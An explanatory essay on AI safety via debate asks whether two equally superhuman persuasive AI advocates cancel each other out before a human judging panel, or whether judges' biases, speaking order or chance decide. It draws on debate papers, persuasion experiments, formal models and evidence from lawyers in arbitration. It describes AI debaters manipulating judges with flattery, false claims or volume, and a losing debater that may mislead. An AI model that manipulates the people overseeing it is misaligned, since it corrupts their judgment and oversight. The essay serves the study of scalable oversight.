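# Do equally superhuman opposing advocates cancel out, or do judges' biases decide?

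## The contest and the competing predictions about it

AI debate is a proposed way to get trustworthy answers from AI systems that know more than the people questioning them. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who may understand it far less well decides which one won. People disagree about what would happen if both systems were also far more persuasive than any human. Some expect their manipulation to cancel out, so that the better reasons win. Others expect that once rhetoric is balanced, the verdict will depend on the judge's biases, the order of speaking, or luck.

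Suppose a government asks a panel of fifteen citizens to decide how much weight the law should give to the interests of digital minds, meaning future computer systems that might be able to suffer or want things. Two AI systems address the panel. Advocate A argues that a digital mind's interests should count as much as a person's similar interests, and Advocate B argues that they should count for little or nothing. Both know the relevant philosophy and neuroscience better than anyone alive, and each has been assigned to win. The panel votes after hearing them, and there is no answer key to check its decision against.

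### The debate protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced a game in which two AI systems debate each other before a human judge.

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human reads the exchange and names the winner.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum reward), so neither profits by helping its opponent.

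Training uses self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs. A system repeatedly debates a copy of itself and learns from the verdicts to do whatever wins. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no further reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

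The citizen panel differs from this design in two ways. First, Irving and colleagues wanted debates mainly as a source of training signal, and a trained system could then answer the question without a debate. Random errors do limited harm over thousands of training verdicts, but the panel votes only once. Second, each system in the 2018 game picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so the rules don't force either one to defend a falsehood. The panel's advocates have assigned sides, like lawyers, so B must argue its side even if it has the weaker case.

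The usual reason for using two advocates instead of one well-informed adviser, despite the extra resources required, is that spotting a flaw is harder than recognising it once somebody has pointed it out. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes using a second superhuman system to find the faults in the first one's output. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original paper, likens the arrangement to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The jurors could not have produced the testimony, but they may be able to tell which expert argued better.

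Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues one assigned side to the judge. In a consultancy, the panel would hear only Advocate A and, if A left out an awkward fact, would have to notice the omission without help.

### How persuasive AI systems are now

Good measurements exist for the one-sided case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders could win cash prizes, and the debaters among them chose the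 issues and researched them in advance.

| Human persuaders | Their own effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. In the fourth experiment, the AI competed against canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for Save the Children. The AI raised about 15 pence more for the charity from each participant's £1 bonus than the canvassers did.

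The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits it also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37, and across conditions the number of such claims was closely correlated with persuasion. Accuracy seems to have mattered little. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner actually got wrong (a correlation of 0.05). That strengthens the case for an opponent who can expose errors, but it also raises doubt about how much the opponent would help, since listeners have to assess the corrections too.

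Among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not protect a panel that votes the same afternoon.

These systems are already superhuman by one standard, since they beat the best human persuaders the researchers could recruit. The contest before the panel assumes a much stronger kind of superhuman persuasion. An average shift of roughly 14 points on a 100-point scale is large for a 15-minute chat, but it is far from control over the verdict, and a word limit and a clock would remove the AI's edge over humans. An advocate of the stronger kind would keep its edge under those limits by choosing better sentences, finding the framing that suits a particular panellist, and anticipating its opponent's reply. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test such an advocate, and they never put two persuaders into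 the same conversation. Their experiments give some idea of how persuasive one AI can be, but they don't show what happens when a second AI argues the other side.

### What "equally matched" can mean

Part of an advocate's effect on a judge comes from reasons, the considerations that bear on which answer is right. The rest, rhetorical push, comes from other means, such as flattery, false claims or sheer volume. People who call two advocates "equally matched" may mean any of three things.

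Irving and colleagues make the contest symmetric by having the same model argue both sides. This doesn't guarantee that each side wins equally often, as their own experiment shows. Two players using the same search program argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, one for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels, three chosen by each player. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. The players were equally skilled, but they could show only genuine pixels, which support a true label more easily than a false one. An imbalance could also have worse causes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the systems could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If a model argued warmly for digital minds but half-heartedly against them, a debate between two copies of it would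 be uneven.

**The advocates have equal records.** Two different systems might each win 500 of 1,000 contests. Chess players are rated this way, and the record is easy to check. But one system might win most of the contests on moral questions and lose most of those on technical ones. Judges who voted at random would also produce an even record, whatever the advocates' skill.

**Cancellation requires that the advocates can push this judge equally hard on this question.** Neither a shared model nor an even record ensures this, because persuasive power varies with the issue and the listener. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten issues. It was 8.7 points among people who began fairly hostile to the stance and 3.7 among people who began fairly friendly to it, perhaps partly because the friendly ones had less room to move.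 On digital minds, A may have moving stories of suffering to tell, while B can appeal to the everyday intuition that a computer is a thing. Nobody could verify beforehand that these would sway the panel equally, because the panel can hear the contest for the first time only once.

Equality must also refer only to how strongly each advocate's rhetoric moves the panel. If the combined effects of the two advocates' rhetoric and reasons were equal, the panel would by definition end where it began, and the side with the better reasons would need to have the weaker rhetoric.

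### Four predictions

Suppose A and B do push this panel equally hard. Four things could still determine the verdict, and each would show up differently if someone could rerun the contest with one feature changed.

The optimistic prediction is that **reasons decide**, because the advocates' equal rhetorical skill cancels out and leaves the verdict that reasons alone would produce. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on a related claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If reasons decide, a new panel, a reversed speaking order or a repeat should give the same result, though a new discovery about which computer systems can suffer might change it.

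The second prediction is that **bias decides**. A judge's bias is a stable leaning that does not come from reasons. Irving and colleagues raise this worry under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" and cite belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. One remedy they suggest is a majority vote of several judges. A vote among fifteen panellists would smooth out individual quirks, but not a leaning that most of them share. Changing the panel would test this prediction. If it is right, people who grew up with robot companions and people who lost their jobs to software would hear the same speeches and vote opposite ways.

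**Speaking order may decide** the contest instead. Irving and colleagues allow that each new statement might swing the judge back to the other side, right up to the end, in which case the debate never settles and the last speaker wins. They also note that going first could be an advantage or a handicap. Researchers can measure both effects by asking judges for their opinion after every statement, or by holding the debate twice with the order reversed. If the panel backs whichever advocate speaks last both times, speaking order decided the result.

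The last possibility is that **chance decides**. Two superb advocates might hold the panel so close to an even split that one panellist's poor night's sleep decides the result. Such noise is whatever would come out differently if the same contest ran again with nothing changed. The advocates may also add to it. Irving and colleagues observe that a Go player who is behind does well to start a large, messy fight, since only winning counts, not the margin. They expect a losing debater to have the same incentive. It might look for subtle arguments that could prove important, or it might mislead.

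These predictions can each be partly true of the same contest, so the practical question is how much of the verdict each one explains. Researchers who work on debate do not consider the matter settled. In the online discussion of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, one commenter found it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would convey subtle truths rather than end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge". One of the paper's authors replied that they were "also pretty unsure" and keen to see experiments. The author saw some hope in versions of debate that narrow the dispute to a single small claim, because a debater can then lose on one manipulative move and cannot hide it among many others.

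### Why the answer matters for moral questions

Irving and colleagues already singled out moral questions as the hard ones in their 2018 paper. They wrote that a reader might accept that honest debaters win arguments about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and still ask, "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" In its announcement, OpenAI likewise called for tests on value-laden questions where human biases play a role.

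Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and his writing on philosophical progress, worried in the 2025 discussion of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debaters would lead human judges to questions unlike any they had considered before. The judges would then give confused answers, or would need slow philosophical reflection that the procedure leaves no time for. He also described human philosophy as path dependent, because people who accept a wrong argument are then hard to talk out of it. He hoped that humanity can still make progress if left alone, but wrote that the process "probably can't withstand much external optimization pressure". Two advocates who each optimise every sentence to win would put a great deal of that pressure on judges.

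Geoffrey Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, broadly shared the concern but thought it less likely to prove decisive. He pointed to a follow-up, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. By his account, it assumes that people judge ordinary questions correctly most of the time, and looks for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate strays too far from such questions. He compared this to physicists who knew roughly where Newton's theory had been tested before anyone had a replacement for it. Such a protocol might give the panel no verdict on digital minds. Irving conceded that the method will not be competitive if the questions that matter most are all too far from ordinary ones.

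A third participant, whose comment contains the phrase "the wrong kind of moral deliberation", distinguished questions with a true answer that is hard to find from questions with no true answer, where people can only weigh their intuitions against one another to discover what they want. The participant placed ethics firmly in the second group. They sympathised with Wei Dai's worry that humanity could waste most of the future's value by deliberating badly, even with AI systems that do what people intend, but considered this separate from the technical problem of making debate work.

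The separation is reasonable when debate is used to train AI systems on questions that have answers. It fails for the citizen panel, where the debate is itself the moral deliberation. Even if ethics has no truth to find, panellists can still distinguish a reason they would stand by next year from a phrase that swayed them at a weak moment. If such reasons decide the contest, the panel learns something about its own values, but if a shared bias decides it, the government gets back the opinion the panel already held, with the added authority of having been tested by two superhuman experts.

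## What equal persuasive power cancels and what it leaves

Whether equal manipulation cancels is partly a matter of arithmetic, which a small model can illustrate. The model's numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how strong the reasons or the biases are on a question like digital minds. It still helps show which conclusions follow from equal persuasive power alone and which need a further assumption.

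### Adding up the influences on a judge

Imagine that everything that moves one member of the citizen panel pushes her along a line. Positive numbers favour Advocate A, who speaks for digital minds, and negative numbers favour Advocate B. Her position depends on:

- r, how strongly the reasons favour A;
- b, her bias;
- mA and mB, the two advocates' rhetorical pushes;
- e, the noise.

She votes for A if r + b + mA − mB + e is above zero. The noise follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and this fixes the unit for everything else. Reasons worth 1 are about as large as a typical random swing in her judgement. The probability that she votes for A is then

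P(A) = Φ(r + b + mA − mB).

Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the normal distribution function, which turns a number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84%, Φ(2) is 98% and Φ(−1) is 16%. The further the sum of the fixed influences is above zero, the less likely a random swing is to bring the total below zero.

The two pushes appear only as a difference, so equal pushes cancel, whether each is worth 5 or 5,000, and leave Φ(r + b). People who believe in cancellation are right about this, but they also expect the verdict that reasons alone would produce, Φ(r). They get it only if the bias b is also zero.

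### Two manipulators and one biased judge

Suppose A has the better case, with r = 1, but the panellist has always thought of computers as appliances and leans the other way, with b = −1.5. Each advocate can push her by 5.

| Who addresses the panellist | Sum of influences | Chance that she votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 − 1.5 + 5 = 4.5 | 99.9997% |
| B alone | 1 − 1.5 − 5 = −5.5 | about 1 in 50 million |
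| Both | 1 − 1.5 + 5 − 5 = −0.5 | 31% |
| Both, but she has no bias | 1 + 5 − 5 = 1 | 84% |

With one advocate, the verdict depends entirely on which side got to speak. Adding an opposing advocate is a real improvement, because nobody can then determine the verdict by choosing the speaker. But the panellist still gives the wrong verdict 69% of the time. She would be more accurate if a coin toss decided which single advocate spoke, because she would then be right half the time.

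Putting a biased judge on a panel makes things worse if the other panellists share her bias. If fifteen people each have a 31% chance of voting for A, and their random errors are independent, A wins a majority only about 6% of the time. With fifteen unbiased panellists, each with an 84% chance of voting for A, A would win a majority 99.9% of the time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the same distinction between random and systematic error in a more formal setting. Its protocol can correct for noise in human answers by sampling enough of them, but systematic error needs a separate defence.

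The example slightly understates what debate can do, because it assumes the panellist would have considered the reasons anyway. If she had never come across them, r would have played no part in her thinking, and she would have backed A only 7% of the time (Φ(−1.5)). A debate that brings the reasons to her attention raises that to 31%, even if it leaves her bias unchanged.

A push of 5 is far larger than any that researchers have measured. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, come closest to measuring m while an opponent is present. They wrote 68 AI debates about four detective stories, in which one debater accuses the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to use a manipulative device: a planted first impression, a logical fallacy, empty jargon or sheer length.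 Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the device (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

Their statistical model is close to the additive one and differs mainly in using a slightly different curve from Φ. It adds a push to each verdict's baseline, weighted +1, −1 or 0 depending on which side got the device. For a judge who is otherwise evenly split, 8.6 points corresponds to a push of about 0.2. This estimate is for crude devices in a short text, and Liu and colleagues kept only debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

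In one-to-one conversation, today's AI systems appear to produce pushes larger than that but far smaller than 5. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders. A push of 5 would raise someone's chance of supporting the policy from one in a thousand to 97%.

Liu and colleagues manipulated only one side at a time, so they measured the push from one side but did not test whether two pushes cancel. An easy and direct test would be to rewrite both sides of the same debate and check whether the verdict returns to the baseline. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the jargon. The model treats each push as having a fixed size, but a good opponent might shrink it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated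 side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them, but people who were already sceptical of that side may also have looked harder for tricks.

### Why a perfectly symmetric contest is a coin toss

Game theory gives a version of the cancellation result that doesn't require influences to add up. A strategy is a complete plan for what to say in every possible situation. The contest is symmetric if swapping the two sides' strategies always swaps their chances of winning. In a symmetric contest, if A wins 70% of the time with strategy X against B's strategy Y, then B must win 70% of the time with X against A's Y.

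The advocates can't swap speeches, because they argue for different conclusions. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* allows for this by relabelling the strategies. In Matching Pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Relabelling heads and tails for one player makes their positions equivalent. In the panel's contest, every strategy available to one advocate would need an equally effective counterpart for the other. If A told the story of a suffering machine, B's counterpart could be the story of a family that lost its home because a court put a program's interests first.

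In a zero-sum contest with finitely many strategies, there is a winning probability that A can guarantee whatever B does, and that B can prevent A from exceeding. Game theorists call it the value of the game. The proof that the value is one half is short:

1. Suppose the value were above one half. A would then have a strategy, perhaps a random mixture of several, that wins more than half the time against anything B does.
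2. By symmetry, B has a counterpart strategy that wins more than half the time against anything A does.
3. Let both use these strategies against each other. Each would win more than half the time, which is impossible.
4. The same argument with the sides exchanged rules out a value below one half.

*Nash equilibria of symmetric zero-sum games*, a LessWrong post, explains informally that a player who was doing worse could copy the opponent. *Symmetric zero-sum two-person game* (Gass and Harris, 2001) gives the game's value as zero because it counts gains and losses instead of winning probabilities.

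If the contest is symmetric no matter which side is right, A wins half the time whether A is right or wrong, so the verdict gives no information about which side is right. Someone who thought A was 70% likely to be right beforehand should still put it at 70% after A wins.

A useful contest has to be asymmetric somewhere, and cancellation helps only if reasons are the only asymmetry left. In the additive model, equal persuasive power makes the rhetoric symmetric, but reasons (r) and bias (b) can still tip the result. An even record doesn't prove that both are absent, because the better side wins exactly half the time when r = 1 and b = −1, just as it does when both are zero.

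A contest can also easily be made fair to the advocates without becoming more accurate. According to the LessWrong post, flipping a coin to decide who plays which position makes any game symmetric. White has an advantage in chess, for example, but two equally good players who draw lots for colours each have an even chance of winning. If two AI companies drew lots for which of their systems should defend digital minds, each company would likewise have an even chance, but the panel could still reject digital minds nine times in ten.

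### Three different worries about bias

People who expect bias to decide a balanced contest may mean only that the bias remains. The panellist in the example would vote for A 31% of the time without advocates, provided she knew the reasons, and she votes for A at the same rate after hearing both. The contest wasted some effort but left her no worse off than an unaided judge.

The contest might instead amplify the judge's bias. Two brilliant advocates would give her excellent arguments for both sides, and she could keep the ones she likes and find fault with the rest. If this doubled her lean from −1.5 to −3, her chance of voting for A would fall to 2%.

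Alternatively, hundreds of polished claims and rebuttals may leave the judge unable to tell which considerations matter, so that she falls back on what she already thought. If reasons kept only a fifth of their force, so r counted as 0.2, she would vote for A 10% of the time.

Her verdicts alone can't separate amplified bias from drowned reasons, since A's chances fall in both cases. A neutral judge's verdicts can.

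| What the contest does | A's chance with the biased judge (b = −1.5) | A's chance with a neutral judge (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias merely remains | 31% | 84% |
| Bias doubles | 2% | 84% |
| Reasons lose four-fifths of their force | 10% | 58% |

If amplification doubles a judge's bias, the neutral judge has none to double and still backs the better side 84% of the time. If the advocates drown out the reasons, the neutral judge is left close to guessing. Extra noise would pull both the neutral and the biased judge towards 50%. To tell these effects apart, an experimenter needs questions with known answers, judges with different leanings, and a record of how the same kind of judge does without the contest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes such a record, comparing debate with both consultancy and a judge who sees only the answer.

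*Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling human judges in debate with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well people tell two things apart from how inclined they are to give one answer. The biased panellist votes for A 31% of the time when A has the better case (r = 1) and 0.6% of the time when B does (r = −1). Applying the inverse of Φ converts these percentages to positions on the line, −0.5 and −2.5. The gap between them, 2, measures how much the reasons move her, and the midpoint, −1.5, is her bias. If the reasons were drowned out, the gap would narrow, and if her bias were amplified, the midpoint would move further from zero.

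Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a design that can begin to tell these apart. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for roughly half of the judges to start with a correct general belief and half with a false one. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read an exchange, and chose again. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides, and the two sides spoke simultaneously. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. When a single advocate argued for the true statement in some runs and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change well within chance.

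If bias had merely remained, the debate figure would have stayed near 41%, and if debate had amplified bias or drowned out the reasons, the figure would not normally have risen. So none of the three worries describes the main effect of debate on these people and these questions. This is good evidence for debate at today's level of persuasion, but the average could hide a group that moved the wrong way, and Claude Opus 4.5 limited to 100 words a turn is not a superhuman manipulator.

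Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. With no planted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall could be chance (p = .068), but drowned-out reasons would also lower the accuracy of a judge that already knew most of the answers.

Researchers can study the effect of stronger persuaders by tracking the judge's verdicts as the debaters improve. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tracks the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones throughout training. If that correlation falls towards zero, the verdicts are becoming unrelated to the truth, and comparing neutral and biased judges would then show why.

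None of this carries over directly to the citizen panel, which has no answer key. But researchers could change the panel to test for bias, and change the reasons it hears to see whether reasons still affect the vote. Some panels might hear that a widely accepted test had found signs of suffering in digital minds, and others that the test had found none. Everyone would know that the scenario was hypothetical. If both versions produced much the same vote, something other than reasons would be deciding it.

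### When effort multiplies instead of adding

Economists studying lobbying, advertising and lawsuits reached a similar result. They use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. In the simplest version, from a literature that Gordon Tullock began in 1980, a contestant's chance is its share of the total effort. A contestant that spends 30 against a rival's 10 wins three times in four.

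Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, asked when a formula of this kind would describe an audience weighing evidence. Their example is a court that hears a plaintiff and a defendant. The strength of each side's evidence depends on how far the truth favours it and on how much effort it puts in. The court compares the two by their ratio, and uses Bayes' rule to combine that ratio with what it believed beforehand. For advocates A and B, the result is

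odds for A = merit odds × bias odds × (A's effort ÷ B's effort).

"Effort" here means what a side's work achieves, so doubling the budget doesn't necessarily double the effort. If both sides achieve the same amount, the last factor is 1 and has no effect, however large that amount is.

Suppose the merits favor A by 2 to 1 and the court's bias favors B by 3 to 1. With equally effective advocates, A's odds are 2 × 1/3, or 2 to 3, which is a 40% chance of winning. In an unbiased court, A's chance would be 67%. If A's effort were a hundred times as effective as B's, A would win 98.5% of the time in the biased court, and with the advantage reversed A would win 0.7% of the time. Skaperdas and Vaidya conclude that both litigants can spend far more without changing their chances or the court's probability of discovering the truth.

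Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, call a lawsuit just if the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's true degree of fault. If the defendant is two-thirds at fault, the plaintiff's success should be 67%, but equal effort by both sides produces 40%.

The ratio formula is essentially the additive model, because taking logarithms turns its multiplications into additions. Merit, bias and the two efforts become r, b, mA and −mB. The ratio formula's curve for converting the sum into a probability has a slightly different shape, which Liu and colleagues also used. Both models assume that effort works in the same proportion for each side, so their agreement is weaker support for cancellation than it looks.

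Skaperdas and Vaidya's full formula also covers the two worse worries. One parameter describes a court that gives one side's evidence more weight than the other's. If a court began 3 to 1 against A, a 25% chance, and also discounted A's evidence by a factor of three, A's chance after the evidence would be 18% instead of 40%, so hearing the evidence would have amplified the court's bias. Another parameter describes how sensitive the court is to evidence at all. As it approaches zero, the evidence has less and less effect on the decision, and A's chance falls back toward 25%.

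These percentages assume that a court that considers A's claim 40% likely to be right finds for A 40% of the time. Many courts instead find for whichever side seems more likely to be right. Under that rule, a court that always ended at 40% would find against A every time, so a moderate bias is enough to make the better side always lose.

In some models, greater effort on both sides changes the odds. Skaperdas and Vaidya also consider a contest in which effort gives each side a chance of finding one convincing piece of evidence, and the side that is right finds it more easily. Suppose it is three times as easy for that side, and the court responds strongly to evidence that goes unanswered. In a simple version of their formula, averaged over courts with evenly spread leanings, the side that is right wins 52% of the time when both sides make little effort to search and 70% when both search as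 hard as they can. Two advocates with superhuman skill at finding evidence might therefore improve the verdict, while equally superhuman skill at flattery would not change it.

### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made an informal version of this point in 2017, in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He calls a method of winning disputes a symmetric weapon if it works as well for the bad side as for the good one. Violence and rhetoric are examples. A health agency can film a moving documentary about a smoker who died of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos and who survived thanks to research the company funded. If both sides have good film-makers, Alexander expects the two documentaries to be equally convincing whatever the facts are.

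Alexander considers logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, under good conditions, the side that is right can present stronger evidence. In the model, rhetoric supplies m and logic supplies r. A side that relies on rhetoric alone should win about half its contests over time, and Alexander says that when it does win, it will "win by coincidence".

His 50% is the value of the symmetric game, and it assumes that the audience doesn't already favor one side. A tobacco company addressing a room full of smokers would do better than 50% even with an average film. Equally persuasive advocates therefore leave the result to the audience's bias, or to chance if the audience is neutral.

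Alexander admits that logic is slow and works only on people who will listen in good faith. He hopes that a weak signal builds up, so that the better side wins slightly more often than chance at first and much more often later. If r is only 0.1, an unbiased judge picks the better side 54% of the time. That edge adds up over thousands of disputes about smoking, but it helps a panel that votes once very little.

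An asymmetry can also favour the wrong side, a possibility Alexander took up in a follow-up essay, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019). A false answer may be simpler, more flattering or more vivid than the true one, so that equally skilled advocates push with unequal force. If B's false answer gave B a push of 6 against A's 5, the difference would cancel reasons worth 1 in A's favour, and even an unbiased panellist would be left at 50%.

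Carro and colleagues found tentative evidence of this when they let groups of judges deliberate. In groups of similar judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In groups of diverse judges, the pattern reversed.

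## Evidence from courts, arbitration and political campaigns

Trained human persuaders argue against each other every day before arbitrators, courts and voters. Their contests let us compare how judges decide when neither side has a professional, when one side does, and when both do. Nobody has made that comparison with AI advocates on a moral question. But none of these human persuaders is superhuman, so their contests can't show what happens at the level of persuasive power the citizen panel would face.

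### Lawyers in arbitration

Ashenfelter and Bloom, in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1993), examined whether people hire lawyers both to exploit an opponent and to avoid being exploited themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hiring a lawyer has this structure if a lawyer helps a lot against an unrepresented opponent but two opposing lawyers cancel out, so that both parties pay for a result they could have had without lawyers.

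Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013) tested the idea with fuller data in an article of the same name. They collected 814 New Jersey pay disputes from 1978 to 1995, mostly between towns and their police officers. The disputes went to final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a percentage raise and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. If the union asks for 6% and the town offers 2%, an arbitrator who thinks 3% is fair should pick the town's offer.

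The article also reports three older studies by other researchers, on workers' grievances about dismissal, civil claims in Pittsburgh, and child custody in two California counties. The last column of the table shows the additive model's predictions. The model estimates the effect of each side's lawyer from cases in which only that side had one, then adds the two effects.

| Outcome measured | Neither side has a lawyer | Only this side has one | Only the opponent has one | Both have one | Model's prediction for both |
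|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey employer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% | 46% |
| Union wins dismissal grievance | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% | 65% |
| Mother gets custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% | 65% |
| Share of Pittsburgh plaintiff's claim awarded | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% | 48% |

The New Jersey figures look very much like cancellation. Having a lawyer raised an employer's chance of winning by 30 percentage points when the union had none, and a union's chance by 22 points when the employer had none. When both sides had lawyers, the employer's predicted chance of winning was 46%, close to the 41% when neither did. The small rise reflects the slightly larger effect of the employer's lawyer, which was 0.78 in the model's units, compared with 0.65 for the union's.

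In the custody cases, the opposing lawyers had unequal effects. A father's lawyer alone cut the mother's chance of custody by 26 percentage points, while a mother's lawyer alone raised it by 11. When both parents had lawyers, mothers did worse than when neither did, by about as much as the model predicts.

The Pittsburgh results don't fit the formula. A plaintiff's lawyer added 22 points to the share of the claim awarded when the defendant had no lawyer, but 41 points when the defendant had one. The formula is only a rough guide here because these figures aren't win rates, but the mismatch is large. A lawyer's most valuable work may be answering the other lawyer. If so, a good opponent weakens an advocate's influence as well as balancing it. That would be good news for the citizen panel, but one result is weak evidence for it.

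The New Jersey result is uncertain because only 61 of the 814 cases had no lawyer on either side, which makes the 41% imprecise. Allowing for sampling error, employers' true win rate could be anywhere from 9 points lower to 17 points higher when both sides had lawyers than when neither did.

The more serious problem is selection. Suppose that lawyers had no influence on arbitrators but represented only clients with strong cases. When only one side had a lawyer, that side would usually have a strong case. Cases with two lawyers or none would be a mixture. The table would look much as it does now, and the model would still predict well, because the strengths of the two sides' cases would add up just as pushes do.

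Ashenfelter and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is smaller for wages than for disputes about past events, because a lawyer with a weak case can talk the client into a more reasonable offer. When they compared disputes with similar offers, using the 620 cases for which they knew both offers, employers with a lawyer still won about 26 percentage points more often, and unions about 25. Employers also won more often in years when their use of lawyers caught up with the unions'. A 10-point gain in relative use went with a 4.7-point rise in their share of victories. Lawyers choosing among cases would not easily produce that pattern, though it rests on only 18 years of data. Custody is the most exposed of the four to this problem, because nearly every mother wanted custody, while the fathers who hired lawyers may have been the ones who wanted it too.

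Ashenfelter and colleagues cite experiments that offered lawyers by lottery to tenants and to juveniles accused of offences. In both, the offer improved results, so giving one side a lawyer helps that side in at least some courts. But because these experiments offered a lawyer to one side only, they don't test whether opposing lawyers cancel out. A proper test would randomly assign lawyers to each side independently and compare all four combinations.

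Even if the lawyers' efforts did cancel, it isn't clear whether the cases were then decided by reasons or by bias, in the model's terms. Employers lost 59% of the cases without lawyers. They may have made stingier offers than the facts warranted, or arbitrators may have favoured unions, and nobody has an independent record of which offer was fairer in each case to settle this. New Jersey also removed some of the bias beforehand by letting each party veto arbitrators, so either could keep out anyone known to favour the other side. The government could let both advocates reject panellists in the same way, but that would not remove a bias that nearly everyone shares.

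Lawyers sometimes improved a dispute by restraining their own clients. Between 1978 and 1983, employers with lawyers offered raises more than half a percentage point higher than employers without them. That effect later vanished, while the share of employers and unions with lawyers rose to about 90%. The panel's advocates couldn't provide this benefit, because they aren't allowed to soften their positions.

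### How much the individual lawyer matters

The arbitration figures don't account for differences in skill between lawyers. If lawyers do differ in skill, one side can still have an advantage when each has a lawyer. This is hard to measure because clients choose their lawyers, and a famous lawyer's record may owe a good deal to easy cases.

Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, avoided this problem by using data from the public defender's office that serves Las Vegas, which assigns felony cases to its lawyers at random. They studied 76 defenders and 11,866 cases. Random assignment gave every defender a similar mix of clients, so persistent differences in outcome must come largely from the defenders. Clients of a defender at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to be locked up than clients of one at the 10th percentile, and their expected sentence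 was 1.2 months shorter. In *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment*, Abrams and Yoon (2008) found that they could explain twice as much of the variation in sentence length when they considered which lawyer handled the case as well as the facts about the case and the defendant.

Fourteen points is roughly half the effect of having a lawyer in New Jersey, though the comparison is loose because the outcomes differ. These defenders worked in the same office and drew from the same pool of cases, so sharing a profession and an employer evidently doesn't make two advocates equally matched.

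The choice of lawyer can matter even when the stakes are high. Philadelphia randomly assigned public defenders to one in five murder defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer, and the court appointed private lawyers for the rest. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton found that, compared with the appointed lawyers, public defenders cut the murder conviction rate by 19% and the chance of a life sentence by 62%.

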